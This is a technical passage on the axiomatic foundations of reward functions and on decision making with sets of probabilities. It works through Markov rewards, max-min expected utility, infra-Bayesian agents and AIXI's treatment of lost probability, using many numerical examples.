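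4. The empty history has utility 0, so r is the utility of step t alone.

Pitis's proof works in the same way, with dynamic consistency in place of memorylessness.

Valuing a history by the plain sum of its rewards requires a stronger axiom, additivity. Under this axiom, replacing an opening shared by two options must not change the agent's choice between them, even when the opening occurs in only part of a lottery. The agent prefers "tA with probability p, otherwise C" to "tB with probability p, otherwise D" if p · m(t) · [u(A) − u(B)] is greater than (1 − p) · [u(D) − u(C)]. If we remove t, the same condition applies without m(t). The two conditions agree for all lotteries only if m(t) = 1. A still stronger constraint, meant for goal-seeking agents, makes each reward the difference between the values of two states, so the total reward depends only on the first and last states.

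### Temporal indifference

Bowling and colleagues state their axiom as an indifference between two lotteries. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B, the agent finds these equally good:

- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

The difference in utility between tA and tB is therefore γ(t) times that between A and B. If γ(t) = 1, the agent has an even chance of each history and does not care which one the extra step delays. To derive the reward, let A be a history h and B the empty history. Equating the expected utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(th) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), so the reward is again u(t). Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, temporal indifference is necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward with such discounts.

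Suppose a tourist spends each day of a holiday in a museum (M) or a park (P), and no holiday is worth 0. Let u(M) = 1. Three comparisons determine the rest:

- A park day is as good as a 50 per cent chance of a museum day, so u(P) = 0.5.
- One museum day is as good as a 62.5 per cent chance of two, so u(MM) = 1.6 and γ(M) = 0.6.
- Two park days are as good as one museum day, so u(PP) = 1 and γ(P) = 1.

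Museums tire the tourist, so the days after a museum visit count for less. The park followed by the museum is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the reverse order is worth 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3. The same three answers rank holidays of any length. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that works this way and computes the discount after a step t as u(tt)/u(t) − 1. This formula is undefined when t has reward 0, so the algorithm would then have to follow t with some other step.

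Temporal indifference is almost the same as memorylessness, but it keeps the multiplier γ(t) at or below 1 and allows it to be 0. When it is 0, nothing after the step matters, so the agent is indifferent between tA and tB even if it prefers A to B. Memorylessness forbids this. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* states that the two axioms are equivalent for discounts of any size, but this therefore holds only if γ(t) is positive. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates memorylessness to allow for terminal events, where the multiplier is 0.

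These preferences concern finite histories, while a policy may run forever. Bowling and colleagues say that an agent prefers one policy to another if, from some time on, it always prefers the history so far under the first. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this definition natural but only one possible choice. The definition can leave policies unranked. For example, if one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, the policy with the higher undiscounted total changes at every step.

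A person who compares unfinished histories may also be thinking about what would come next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that a reward function exists and adds a consistency axiom. Under these assumptions, such comparisons depend on the rewards so far plus an estimate of the value still to come. A history that has earned 1 and ends in a position valued at 6 is then preferred to one that has earned 3 and ends in a position valued at 2, so it would be wrong to infer from this choice that the preferred history has earned more reward.

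### Preferences that no reward sum can express

Suppose a painter has to paint the front door and then the back door, each red or blue, and wants them to differ. The better colour for the back door depends on the colour of the front door. Memorylessness requires the same ranking whatever the front door's colour, so no reward that depends only on the door and its colour can represent the painter's preference. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 result of this kind, that some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones cannot be reproduced by any Markov reward. Memory solves the problem, because if the second percept includes the colour of the front door, the agent can receive a reward for choosing the other colour.

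Some forms of risk aversion have the same problem and the same remedy. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total reward would take a guaranteed 4 over an even chance of 12 or nothing (2 against about 1.73). After earning 36, it would take the gamble instead (about 6.46 against 6.32). Its preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but not memorylessness. Skalse and Abate prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that, with a fixed discount of at least 0.5, two reward functions that rank all infinite histories alike must give totals that differ only in their zero point and unit. This rules out all the standard risk-averse utilities.

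One of them can be expressed with rewards if the discount is allowed to vary. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 − 2^(−G), where G is the undiscounted total of some original rewards, so that a total of 1 is worth 0.5 and a total of 2 is worth 0.75. This utility is memoryless. A step with original reward r gets the new reward 1 − 2^(−r), and all later new rewards are multiplied by 2^(−r).

Aversion to variance is a more serious problem. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it scores a plan by its mean total minus six times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 0, because the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward scores 1, because the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of temporal indifference and suggest adding memory,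 but the agent's preferences also violate independence. It prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, but reverses this preference when each is mixed with an equal chance of 1. Adding memory can't fix this, because no utility function over whole histories can represent such preferences.

Constraints on averages also break independence. Suppose a fishing fleet wants the highest expected profit, provided that the expected change in the fish stock is not negative:

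| Season | Profit | Change in stock |
|---|---|---|
| intensive | 10 | −1 |
| moderate | 4 | 0 |
| light | 2 | 0 |
| closed | 0 | +1 |

The fleet prefers a moderate season to an intensive one, which violates the constraint. Mixed with an equal chance of a closed season, the intensive option gives an expected profit of 5 and no expected change in stock, while the moderate option gives a profit of only 2, so the preference reverses. Continuity fails too. A light season is worse than a moderate one and better than an intensive one, but no lottery between those two is exactly as good as a light season, because any chance of an intensive season violates the constraint. (The corresponding example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats the same history as satisfying the constraint in one argument and violating it in the other.)

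An agent that puts safety first violates only the continuity axiom. It rejects any increase in the probability of disaster, however small, no matter how large the reward. A large penalty for disaster cannot reproduce this behavior in every environment. With a penalty of 1,000,000, an agent would still accept an extra one-in-a-billion risk for an extra reward of 0.01. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers that the agent compares entry by entry, using later entries only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences. In their safety-first model, the first entry is minus the probability of disaster, and the second counts rewards only in histories without a disaster.

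They also prove that such agents, unlike agents with constraints on averages, always have a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. The theorem requires a discount below 1 on every entry, so as stated it does not cover the safety-first model, which does not discount the probability of disaster.

The axioms do not apply to some other goals, because those goals are not about histories. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. Two agents can have identical histories even though only one of them could have gone back. In any one known environment, a reward can penalise the states from which return is impossible, but no single reward does this in all environments.

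### Should goals satisfy the axioms?

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asks whether it is always appropriate to make a goal fit the five axioms. It singles out completeness, which the economist Robert Aumann criticised in 1962 as too demanding. Evidence that people choose inconsistently is a weaker objection to the axioms because, as Bowling and colleagues reply, a person's goal is different from their behaviour in pursuing it.

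Another response is to apply the independence axiom to fewer cases. Some agents receive a bonus for acting unpredictably. If two actions are worth 1 each and the bonus is the entropy of the choice, tossing a fair coin between them is worth 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. Independence would make the coin toss worth 1. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) requires independence only for chance events in the environment, not for the agent's own randomising. For agents that receive such a bonus, it then derives a reward and a discount that depend on state and action, as in Pitis's theorem.

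### Rewards in AIXI's percepts

AIXI receives its reward as part of each percept. If the preferences are about what the agent observes, and they satisfy the five axioms, the agent can calculate the reward from each step. If they belong to a designer who observes something else, the designer can calculate the reward and send it. Bowling and colleagues let the designer multiply each reward by the earlier discounts, so that the agent only has to add up the numbers. The sum expresses the designer's preferences only if the numbers come from this calculation, but AIXI values a high number equally if it comes from somewhere else.

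AIXI needs a Markov reward less than most agents do, because it conditions on the complete history. It could use the trivial reward u(ht) − u(h), which requires only the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* accordingly lets the agent maximise a utility defined on histories.

The same paper says that theorems about reward sums typically rest on Markov assumptions that a universal agent cannot make. Pitis's theorem does rest on such assumptions, unless groups of histories serve as states, but temporal indifference does not, since the proof above uses only steps and histories and the environment can respond to the whole past. The reward, however, must depend on the latest step alone. This restricts goals more when there are no states, because a single percept may reveal very little. For example, an agent that wants to be in a particular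 room cannot calculate its reward from the latest step if several rooms look the same.

Some of AIXI's discount functions do not fit the theorem either. Under Hutter's weighting of 1/k² for the reward at step k, a reward of 1 at the first step is worth more than a reward of 3 at the second (1 against 0.75). If an unrewarded step comes before both, the reward of 3 is worth more (0.33 against 0.25). This reversal violates memorylessness, although the agent is time consistent. Including the time in the percepts would restore memorylessness, because the discount could then depend on the time.

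The theorem also fixes the zero point of the rewards, because the histories being compared can differ in length. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, one action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking the first action has a value of 1 and always taking the second has a value of 2/3. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes these values to −1 and 0, so the agent then prefers the second action, which will probably end the interaction soon.

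## Beliefs as sets of probabilities, 1989 to 2026

Sunehag and Hutter's optimist has a set of probability distributions and values each option at its highest expected value over the set. Economists usually use the lowest expected value instead. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; final version 1989) gave axioms for this cautious rule. The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the term "credal set" for a closed convex set of distributions that represents a belief.

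### Max-min expected utility

The options are acts, as in Savage's theory, but the consequence in a state can now be a lottery with known probabilities. An agent can therefore mix two acts. In every state, the mixture tf + (1 − t)g gives the consequence of f with probability t and that of g otherwise. The ordinary independence axiom says that mixing f and g with the same third act never changes which of them the agent prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace it with two weaker conditions:

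- **Certainty independence:** the agent prefers f to g if and only if it prefers tf + (1 − t)h to tg + (1 − t)h, where h is any act with the same consequence in every state.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if the agent finds f and g equally good, it finds every mixture of them at least as good as either.

The remaining axioms are familiar. The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. An agent satisfies all of them if and only if there is a utility function u and a credal set C such that it ranks acts by

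value(f) = min Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

where the sum runs over the states s and the minimum over the distributions p in C. Unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, its preferences determine C uniquely.

In Ellsberg's urn, 30 balls are red and 60 are black or yellow. Let C contain every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. A bet on red has a value of 1/3, and a bet on black has a value of 0 because there may be no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" has a value of 2/3, and a bet on "red or yellow" has a value of 1/3. These values fit the choices Ellsberg described.

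The urn also shows why the ordinary independence axiom fails. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a value of 0. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets the agent gets, the agent wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains. The two bets hedge each other, so the agent prefers the coin toss to either one. Mixing with a constant act can't provide a hedge, so certainty independence still holds.

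The proof again uses separating hyperplanes. For each act b, a hyperplane gives a distribution P_b under which b's expected utility equals the agent's value for b, and every other act's expected utility is at least as high as the agent's value for that other act. The agent's value for b is therefore b's lowest expected utility over all these distributions.

In the 2011 theory, preferring x to y means accepting the contract x − y. A max-min agent can prefer x to y and still refuse x − y. For example, it prefers a ticket on red to a ticket on black, but it would refuse a contract that pays 1 for red and −1 for black, because the contract's lowest expected value is −1/3.

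### When information upsets the plan

Suppose an urn contains 120 balls, of which 40 are red. The agent thinks that between 30 and 50 are black and that the rest are yellow. It will learn whether the ball drawn is yellow, and if it is not, the agent must then bet on red or black. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins anyway. (The example comes from Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, with red and black exchanged.)

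Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins with 80 of the 120 balls, a chance of 2/3. A plan to bet on red may win with as few as 70, a chance of 7/12, so the agent plans to bet on black. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates each distribution by conditioning, the probability of red is between 4/9 and 4/7. Betting on red now has a worst-case value of 4/9 and betting on black 3/7, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red.

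An agent that foresees this would pay up to 2/3 − 7/12 = 1/12 of the prize not to learn whether the ball is yellow. If yellow had paid nothing, the same agent would have planned to bet on red and done so. As with Allais's gambles, an agent that ignores what can no longer happen cannot carry out both plans. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues tested people on a variation of Ellsberg's problem in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (2020). Most people who were neutral about unknown probabilities both kept to their plans and ignored branches that had not occurred. Most who disliked unknown probabilities failed to do at least one of these.

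One way to restore time consistency is to enlarge the credal set until it is rectangular. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, call a set rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by combining one member's probabilities for the next piece of information with other members' probabilities for what follows. They prove that a max-min agent is time consistent exactly when its credal set is rectangular and it conditions each member separately.

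In the urn, the smallest rectangular set combines any probability of yellow from 1/4 to 5/12 with any share of red among the other balls from 4/9 to 4/7. The value of the plan to bet on black is now 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/7 ≈ 0.571, and the value of the plan to bet on red is still 0.583. The agent plans to bet on red and does so, but it no longer prefers known chances. Its set includes distributions that give red a probability of 0.26 or 0.43, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

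Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their repair reverses the intuitive ranking here. They recommend it for problems where beliefs naturally concern one step at a time, such as a price that rises each day with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, its original set would already be rectangular.

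Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set and let the update depend on the plan. An agent that planned to bet on black conditions only the distributions that make black at least as probable as red. Red then has a probability between 4/9 and 1/2, black has a worst-case value of 1/2, and the agent follows its plan. An agent that planned to bet on red keeps the other half of the set. So two agents with the same original beliefs and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs. If there is also a safe option that pays 19/36 of the prize for any ball that is not yellow, their beliefs must differ, because each agent follows its plan only if the color it planned to bet on has a worst-case probability of at least 19/36.

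Another repair, used in a theory called infra-Bayesianism, is to record what the agent would have received in branches that did not occur. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented the theory as a program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Each element of the agent's belief is an affine measure, a pair (λμ, b) where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. Under this measure, the value of a payoff function f is λ · E[f] + b, with the expectation taken under μ. When the agent makes an observation, it removes the branches that the observation rules out from μ and adds their expected payoff to b.

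If there are n black balls, learning "not yellow" leaves weights of 40/120 on red and n/120 on black, and an offset of (80 − n)/120 for the prize that yellow would have paid. Black has a value of 80/120 for every n, and red may have only 70/120. These are the values from before the draw, so the agent keeps its plan. It then rescales its belief so that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1, which doesn't affect the ranking:

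| Method | Red, after "not yellow" | Black, after "not yellow" | Plan and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| condition each distribution | 0.444 | 0.429 | plans black, bets on red |
| rectangular set | 0.444 | 0.429 | red both times |
| update that depends on the plan | 0.444 | 0.500 | black both times |
| affine measures | 0.444 | 0.556 | black both times |

The last two methods violate Hammond's consistency in subtrees, since the choice between red and black depends on what yellow would have paid. In this respect, an agent using them resembles McClennen's resolute chooser.

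### AIXI's lost probability: death or ignorance

AIXI's universal mixture loses probability because some programs stop producing percepts. The lost amount after a history is the history's probability minus the total probability of its continuations. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter compare two readings of this amount. It can be the probability that the interaction ends, often described as death, or it can express ignorance, if the environment continues but some of the agent's hypotheses make no further predictions.

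On the second reading, a semimeasure ν describes a credal set called its core, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does. The machine in the earlier example writes zeros forever with probability 1/2, and otherwise writes a single 1 and stops. The core of its semimeasure contains every distribution that gives probability 1/2 to the sequence of zeros and divides the other 1/2 in any way among the sequences beginning with 1.

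Probabilities in a semimeasure don't add up in the usual way, so an expectation needs a new definition. For a function f that is never negative, the Choquet integral is

∫ ν(f ≥ b) db

for b from 0 upwards. It slices f into thin horizontal layers and weights each layer by the probability that f reaches it. If ν is an ordinary probability distribution, the result is the ordinary expectation. For the semimeasures in AIXI's mixture and any bounded f, it equals the lowest expectation of f over the core. An agent that maximises it is therefore a max-min agent.

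Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference with the environment from the end of the discussion of rewards above. The safe action gives a reward of 1, while the risky one ends the interaction without a reward half the time and otherwise gives a reward of 2. When the reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, the standard value is 1 for the safe policy and 2/3 for the risky one.

For the Choquet integral, the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so every infinite history has a total of at least 1. The layers up to 1 therefore contribute 1. Above that, ν guarantees an extra 1/2 with probability 1/2, a further 1/4 with probability 1/4, and so on. The risky policy's value is

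1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 4/3

The risky policy now has a higher value than the safe one, even though the Choquet integral is a worst-case value. The worst continuation in the core still gives a reward of 1 at every step, whereas death gives none. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst continuation would give 0 forever and the Choquet value would drop to 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values are equal when no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward.

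So the Choquet ranking depends on which rewards the agent considers possible, even if this environment never gives them, but not on where the reward scale has its zero. Subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the two Choquet values to −2/3 and −1, so the risky policy still ranks higher. Under the death reading, the same change reverses the ranking.

Solomonoff proposed rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1. In this environment, rescaling makes the reward of 2 certain at every step, so the risky policy is worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to match the real chance of death, and they see no canonical way to redistribute it.

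### AIXI with a utility function

Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI maximises the expected utility of whole histories instead of a sum of rewards, so its percepts need not contain rewards. The utility function also covers histories that end after finitely many steps.

An optimal policy exists if the utility is continuous, which means that histories with a long enough common beginning have nearly equal utilities. If it is not continuous, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t. Pressing one step later is always better, but never pressing gives 0. The utility is discontinuous at the history in which the agent waits forever, because histories that agree with it for the first million steps can still have utilities close to 1.

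The ignorance reading also makes values easier to compute. If the utility is continuous and never negative, and both the utility and the probabilities can be approximated from below, then a program can approximate from below both the Choquet value of a policy and the best achievable value. As the program runs, it assigns more probability to particular continuations. Each assignment replaces the worst possible continuation with one that is at least as good, so the estimate never falls.

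Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards are negative, since learning that the interaction continues means learning of further losses, which lowers the estimate. The improvement has limited consequences for AIXI because Leike and Hutter's limit-computable approximation needs only the weaker property that estimates eventually converge.

The death reading allows some utilities that no Choquet integral of this kind can express, because a Choquet agent has to value an interrupted history as if the worst continuation followed. An agent that considers death worse than any continuation, as in the standard calculation of 2/3 above, needs a separate utility for histories that end.

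### Hypotheses that leave something open

Wyeth and Hutter's credal sets arise because programs stop, whereas infra-Bayesianism uses credal sets deliberately. Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) presented the theory as a way to handle environments outside the agent's class. AIXI's class, for example, leaves out any world that contains AIXI. Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as an introduction.

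An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the environment only partially. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can predict how objects will move, but whose hypothesis gives only a set of probabilities for what the people around it will do. The hypothesis is true if the actual probabilities always stay within the set, even if they change from day to day and depend on everything the robot has done.

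The agent averages over hypotheses if it can give them weights. Under Knightian uncertainty, where it has no basis for assigning probabilities, it assumes the worst. Suppose an action yields a reward between 0.3 and 0.5 under one hypothesis and between 0.6 and 0.9 under another. With equal weights, the agent averages the lowest rewards and values the action at 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. Without weights, it values the action at 0.3.

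### Learning under incomplete hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy measure an agent's success against what a true hypothesis guarantees. For a hypothesis M, let f(a) be the lowest expected reward that M allows for action a. Over T rounds, the agent's regret is

T · max f(a) − (expected total reward)

in the worst environment that M allows. The benchmark is modest. If a lever really pays 0.8 on average and the strongest true hypothesis says only "at least 0.7", an agent that earns 0.7 per round has no regret. In return, the guarantee covers environments that actively work against the agent. Several hypotheses may be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them must do about as well as the most favourable one promises.

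Their learning method resembles a betting market. Every hypothesis is a bettor with some initial wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's current prediction. The algorithm sets the odds so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A true hypothesis gains whenever the odds are far from everything it allows, but it can never own more than all the wealth, so this cannot happen too often. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total error over all rounds is at most ln(2 × 1,000/0.01) ≈ 12.2 with a probability of at least 99 per cent. (The error in each round is a squared distance between 0 and 1.)

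An agent can be accurate in this sense and still overestimate its reward. Odds implying that the lever pays 0.9 are consistent with "at least 0.7" even if it really pays 0.8. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that gains whenever the odds imply too high a reward.

They also give a condition for when learning is possible, meaning that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. The condition depends on how much the agent can lose under hypotheses that its actions barely distinguish from its current prediction. Learning is possible if this loss shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of the remaining difference between the hypotheses and the prediction, and if prediction errors grow slowly enough. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every positive power of that difference, no algorithm can achieve such regret.

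For a problem with H steps per episode, S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of about H√(S³AT) over T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Halving the bound on average regret per episode now takes about four times as many episodes, instead of eight.

Their algorithms may need an impractical amount of computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which each hypothesis consists of linear equations that link the action to the average outcome. The algorithm's regret is about √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. The paper also shows that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard.

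### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

Aryal and colleagues' program handles problems with finitely many outcomes in which the agent's actions don't change its future options. A credal set usually has infinitely many members, but its corners are enough to find the worst case, so the program stores only those. The update never creates new corners. At each step, the agent compares the policies on a list, including random ones, by their worst-case values. When its belief has a single element, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as Aryal and colleagues confirmed in four tests.

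In Aryal and colleagues' first comparison, one lever pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which pays with a probability of at least 0.4. At worst, the first lever's probability is 0.7 while the second's is 0.4, so the agent loses an average of 0.3 per step compared with pulling the better lever. The Bayesian agent, which is certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, always pulls the first lever and can lose 0.5. As Aryal and colleagues point out, a uniform prior over all the combinations would also favor the second lever, so the result is weak evidence against Bayesian agents in general.

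Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α foresees this with probability αp + (1 − α)(1 − p). The expected payoff is

10 · [αp + (1 − α)(1 − p)] + (1 − p)

With α = 0.9, taking one box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. One box is better whenever α is above 0.55, and the program chose correctly on both sides of this threshold.

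The agent takes one box because it evaluates whole policies and its model lets the prediction depend on the policy. Pessimism does not affect the choice, because the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which gives each policy a single expected value. Any agent with the same model that maximised expected value over policies would make the same choice.

The last experiment tests worst-case choice more directly. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The reported losses correspond to a chance of 1 per cent per pull over 100 steps, so each pull of the trapped lever loses 9.6 on average compared with the other one. The infra-Bayesian agent has no probability for being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents do, and it may be wrong:

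| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In the mostly safe worlds, a median regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse lever about 99 times out of 100. A Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs did at least as well by this measure in both settings. The infra-Bayesian agent does better only if the prior is badly wrong in the dangerous direction. Thompson sampling hardly helped the misinformed agent, whose median regret with it was 595.2.

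### Worst case or best case

An optimist and a pessimist can have the same set of beliefs and choose differently. Several problems from the earlier discussion of optimism and exploration show how:

| Problem | Worst-case choice | Best-case choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stay for 0.9 per step, or leap for 1 in one environment and 0 in nine | stays | leaps |
| Walk along a row of squares to one that pays 1 or −1 | stays and earns 0 | walks, and gains 3.12 or loses about 6.1 |
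| Press left for 0.3, or try right although one prior threatens punishment | presses left | tries right |
| Two buttons, one to heaven and one to hell | tosses a coin, for 1/2 either way | presses either button, hoping for 1 |

The pessimist avoids disasters that its beliefs allow for, while the optimist avoids being trapped by a false threat. An optimist that overestimates an action takes it and discovers the error, if it survives, but a pessimist that underestimates an action never takes it and so may never discover the error. If the right button really gives a reward of 1, the pessimist gets 0.7 less than it could at every step forever.

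When betting, the optimist may also accept two contracts that together are certain to lose money, and the pessimist may refuse two that together are certain to make money. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) calculates what a max-min agent will pay for a bet when it knows only the limits of a probability. If a ball is red with probability between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent will pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 for red, and up to $40 for one that pays $100 for any other colour. If the tickets are offered separately at $35 and $45, it refuses both, although buying both would guarantee a $20 profit.

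Wyeth and Hutter observe that reading lost probability as ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms do not justify it either, since only the axiom of uncertainty aversion selects the minimum. If we reverse that axiom, so that a mixture of two equally good acts is never better than either, the same proof gives the maximum. Preferences like Ellsberg's are evidence that many people are averse to uncertainty, but they don't show that an agent ought to be.

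A better argument for the worst case is that an agent can guarantee it. If the credal set contains the true distribution, a max-min agent's expected reward is at least the value it calculated, whereas no agent can guarantee its best-case value. This is a good reason to use worst-case values as the standard in a theorem about learning, as Appel and Kosoy do, but a weaker reason to choose by them when nothing in the environment is working against the agent, because the agent then gives up reward for a guarantee that doesn't protect it from anything.

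Kosoy and Pathak's learner combines pessimism with optimism. In its simpler version, it plays each action for a block of rounds and records the average outcome. It starts with a very small set of outcomes that it considers possible, and enlarges the set only when a block's average falls outside it. It chooses the action with the best worst case over this set. Because the set is usually too small, the worst case looks better than it is, so the learner is optimistic about what its opponent can do until it observes worse outcomes. For a million rounds, each block is 10,000 rounds long. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the block length.
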